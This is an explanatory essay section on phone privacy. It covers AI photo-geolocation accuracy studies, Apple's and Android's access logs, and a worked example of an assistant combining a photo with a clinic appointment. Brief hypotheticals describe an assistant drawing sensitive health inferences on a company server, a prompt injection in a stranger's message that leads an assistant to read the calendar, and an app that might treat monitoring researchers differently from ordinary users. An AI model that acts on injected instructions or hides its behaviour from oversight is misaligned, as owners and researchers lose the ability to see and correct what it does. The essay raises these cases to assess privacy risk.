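Screenshots undermine the separation between permissions most, because phones store them in the photo library. An app with access to the whole library can read a screenshot of a calendar without the calendar permission, or find the owner's home on a screenshot of a map without the location permission. Assistants are also getting direct access to what is on the screen. Apple's release notes for iOS 27, which iClarified (2026) reposted, list "onscreen awareness" among the new Siri's abilities.

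### How accurately models locate a photo

Removing a photo's coordinates helps less the more often a model can recognise the scene. In *Where or Who?* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in early November by asking two general-purpose models for the coordinates of each of 4,536 photos from the sharing site Flickr.

| Distance of the guess from the true place | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
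|---|---|---|
| Within 100 metres | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| Within 1 km | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| Within 25 km | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| Within 200 km | 54.9% | 40.3% |
| Within 2,500 km | 81.8% | 71.3% |

These photos are public, so the models might have been trained on them and their coordinates. A model that had memorised the coordinates should often be almost exactly right, but only about 0.5 percent of guesses were within 10 metres. Jiang and colleagues therefore concluded that the models rarely reproduced memorised coordinates.

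Ordinary roads were harder to locate. On 5,000 street-level images from around the world, Gemini chose the right country for 66 percent but came within 25 km for only 16 percent. In 274 of these images, the coordinates were visible as text in the picture. A filter that removes only the hidden data in a photo file would not remove that text.

*Not Where You Think* reports higher accuracy with older models, probably because it used its own attack and its own set of pictures. Gemini 3 Flash came within 25 km for 58.5 percent of images and GPT-5 mini for 48.4 percent. Gemini's median error was 9 km, but its mean error was 521 km because a few guesses were wildly wrong. The median better reflects the risk for a typical photo in that set, but it doesn't show whether a particular person's photo would be easy to locate.

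The Flickr figures may not apply to the average phone's photo library either. People tend to publish views and landmarks, whereas a close-up of a letter on a kitchen table gives a model little scenery to work with. (It may not need any, if the letter has an address at the top.)

Other pictures by the same person can make a photo easier to locate. Specialised programs locate a photo by comparing it with a database of photos whose locations are known, and Jiang and colleagues found that these programs often match the photographer's style or camera instead of the place. One of them, GeoRanker, placed 6.4 percentage points more photos within 1 km of their true location than Gemini did when the database contained other pictures by the same photographer, but 9.5 points fewer when it did not.

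Jiang and colleagues rightly present this as a flaw in how researchers rank such programs, since a high score can overstate how well a program recognises places. It also matters for privacy, because if someone has published years of photos with coordinates, a stranger could use them as a reference collection to help locate that person's next photo, even if it has no coordinates.

### What the logs record

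iPhones have two relevant logs, and Android phones have the Privacy Dashboard.

| Log | What an entry shows | How long the phone keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Privacy Report | Which app used a type of data or a sensor, and when; which internet domains it contacted | 7 days, once the owner turns it on |
| Apple Intelligence & PCC Report | Requests that left the device for Private Cloud Compute or an outside company's model | 15 minutes by default, or 7 days |
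| Android's Privacy Dashboard | Which app used the camera, microphone or location, and when; for other data, only that the app used it recently | 24 hours or 7 days, depending on the version |

According to Apple's *About App Privacy Report*, the App Privacy Report records nothing until the owner turns it on. The phone encrypts the report and does not send it to Apple. Turning the report off deletes it. Its list of internet domains helps show where data might have gone, although it leaves out private browsing sessions in browser apps.

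The Apple Intelligence & PCC Report is more useful for questions put to Apple's own AI. According to Apple, it covers requests to Private Cloud Compute, including those that start on an Apple Watch, and requests to other companies' models if the owner has allowed them to work with features such as Siri. It can miss recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. The owner can export the report as a file. Apple says the file may be empty if the device has sent nothing to Apple's servers since the owner chose how long to keep the report. Several journalists at 9to5Mac tried the seven-day setting soon after the feature's release and found only empty reports.

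Android's Privacy Dashboard gives the most detail for location, the camera and the microphone. Android Developers' *Explain access to more sensitive information* describes a separate timeline for each. For calendars and contacts, BGR's *These Built-In Android Features Show Every Privacy Permission You've Ever Granted* says the owner sees only a label such as "Accessed in the past 24 hours". The Dashboard originally covered one day. Google's *Manage permissions from the privacy dashboard* says it covers seven days from Android 13 onwards, but Android Authority's *Privacy Dashboard's new 7-day view is not going to wait* (2024) dates the seven-day view to a November 2024 update.

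### One question about a photo and an appointment

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "How far is the place in this photo from my next appointment?" The photo shows a café beside a harbour and has no coordinates. The appointment is at a cancer clinic. The assistant is an ordinary app from an outside company, and its model runs on that company's servers.

| Step | Permission needed | Apple's App Privacy Report | Android's Privacy Dashboard |
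|---|---|---|---|
| The owner chooses the photo in the picker | None | Possibly an entry for photos | Probably nothing |
| The app reads the next appointment | Calendar | Possibly nothing | A label saying that the app used the calendar recently |
| The app sends both to its server | None that the owner has to approve | The server's domain | Nothing |
| The model recognises the harbour and finds the clinic's address | None | Nothing | Nothing |
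| The server returns the distance | None | The same domain | Nothing |

The calendar entry on the iPhone is uncertain because Apple names only some of the data types that the report covers. iDrop News' *iPhone Privacy Check-in* lists more of them, including the photo library and screen recording, but not calendars.

The app never needs the location permission, so the location history in both logs stays empty unless something else has used location. But the company still has two places from the owner's life and the date the owner will probably be at one of them. It could also infer that the owner has cancer, which might be wrong, since the owner may be taking a parent to the clinic. The owner would have no log entry to check or correct, because the model would make the inference on the company's server, where the phone cannot log it.

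The accuracy of the answer depends on how well the model located the café. If its guess is off by *e* kilometres, the true distance *d* and the answer *d*′ satisfy

|*d*′ − *d*| ≤ *e*.

If an assistant answers that the café is 3 km from the clinic, the answer is useful if the location guess behind it is within a few hundred metres. If the guess is off by 9 km, the café could be next to the clinic or 12 km away. Guesses accurate enough to make such an assistant useful therefore also expose the place.

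The app could reveal less by sending only the photo, receiving the café's coordinates and calculating the distance on the phone. The company would then learn about the café but not the clinic, if the phone could find the clinic's address without asking the same company. Both versions use the calendar and contact the same server, so their log entries could be identical.

If the owner asked Siri instead, the phone might do part of the work. Apple says its AI features can draw on upcoming calendar events. If the request went to Private Cloud Compute, the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report should show the owner that it had left the phone for Apple's servers. The owner would have to rely on Apple's design and the public log of its server software for assurance about what happened there. Exclaves would not help, because the question did not use the live camera.

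### Whether the logs help

The two versions of the assistant show the main weakness of these logs, which is that they record access but not use. Unlike the Privacy Dashboard, the App Privacy Report also lists the internet domains an app contacts. But an assistant contacts its own server for almost every question, so that entry doesn't show whether the app sent a photo, the calendar or neither. And if a prompt injection in a stranger's message caused the assistant to read the calendar, the log entry would look the same as if the owner had asked.

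The logs also show access only after it has happened. Someone who opens a seven-day log once every 30 days can see at most 23 percent of that period, and cannot retrieve anything the app has already sent. Android 17 partly addresses this by showing an indicator whenever a third-party app uses location, as phones already do for the camera and microphone. Tapping the indicator shows which apps have used location recently. The owner may therefore notice the access as it happens, but the indicator would not have appeared in the café example.

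Few people seem to read the logs. In the study by Prange and colleagues, 20 of the 132 participants had Android 12, the first version with the Privacy Dashboard. Seven of those 20 had used the dashboard, and 11 did not know it existed. Of all 132 participants, 108 had opened the older Permission Manager, which lists what each app may use, but most of them did so less than once a month.

The participants also had a poor idea of what they had allowed. Over two weeks, they were asked whether a particular app currently had a certain permission. When it did, they answered correctly 49 percent of the time, wrongly thought it didn't 21 percent of the time, and didn't know the rest of the time. The wrong answers matter most because people have little reason to check a log for access they think they never gave.

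Halfway through the study, the researchers asked participants to visit these settings screens. The number of permission changes did not differ significantly between the first and second weeks. This suggests that telling people about the tools is not enough to make them change permissions, although the participants were mostly young Europeans and the Dashboard was then less than a year old. Prange and colleagues add that low use of the Dashboard is to be expected, because people need it only when something prompts them to look.

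People withdraw permissions, though often for reasons unrelated to a log. The researchers recorded 1,802 withdrawals, some of which Android may have made automatically for unused apps. When asked about 682 of them, participants said in 357 cases that they didn't need the feature and mentioned privacy in 212.

A warning at the right moment may work better. *PrivacyAssist* (2026) describes an Android tool that warns people when an app's behaviour doesn't match its privacy information. Before trying it, 44.2 percent of participants said they were concerned about sensitive data collection, but only 19.2 percent regularly checked app permissions. Afterwards, 73.1 percent said they would cancel an app's installation after such a warning. They may not do so in practice, but the result fits the idea that people respond more readily to a specific problem than to a list they have to look for. The part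 of the tool that runs on the phone uses about 10 percent of the battery in a day.

In 2014, the people interviewed for *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) mostly wanted to finish registering and start using an app. They saw location access as something a map needed. The few who sensed a risk rarely did anything about it. The study's title describes how attitudes have changed since then. If people now know about the data collection but feel unable to prevent it, a more detailed access log will not help them much unless it comes with a choice they consider worthwhile.

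The logs are sensitive too. A week of camera, microphone and location use can show when someone was awake, made calls or travelled, and a jealous partner who knows the phone's passcode may be able to read the logs. 9to5Mac reported that Apple requires a Face ID or Touch ID check before opening its AI report, so that only the owner can see the requests. But anyone who obtains an exported copy may be able to read it without that check. Keeping entries for longer would help an owner who checks once a month, but it would also expose more to anyone else who got into the phone.

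Refusing a permission can itself reveal private information. If an app asked for blood sugar readings and learned that the owner had blocked access, it might guess that the owner had diabetes. Apple's health database therefore returns the same empty result whether the owner has refused access or has no such data. An assistant could leak information in a similar way if it told an outside service that it was not allowed to open a particular folder.

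A log can still be useful if only a few people read it. A researcher who sees a popular app using the microphone at odd times, or contacting an unexpected domain, can warn its other users. For an AI assistant, the researcher would also need to know what the app had sent. The researcher might also miss misbehavior if the app treated other users differently.
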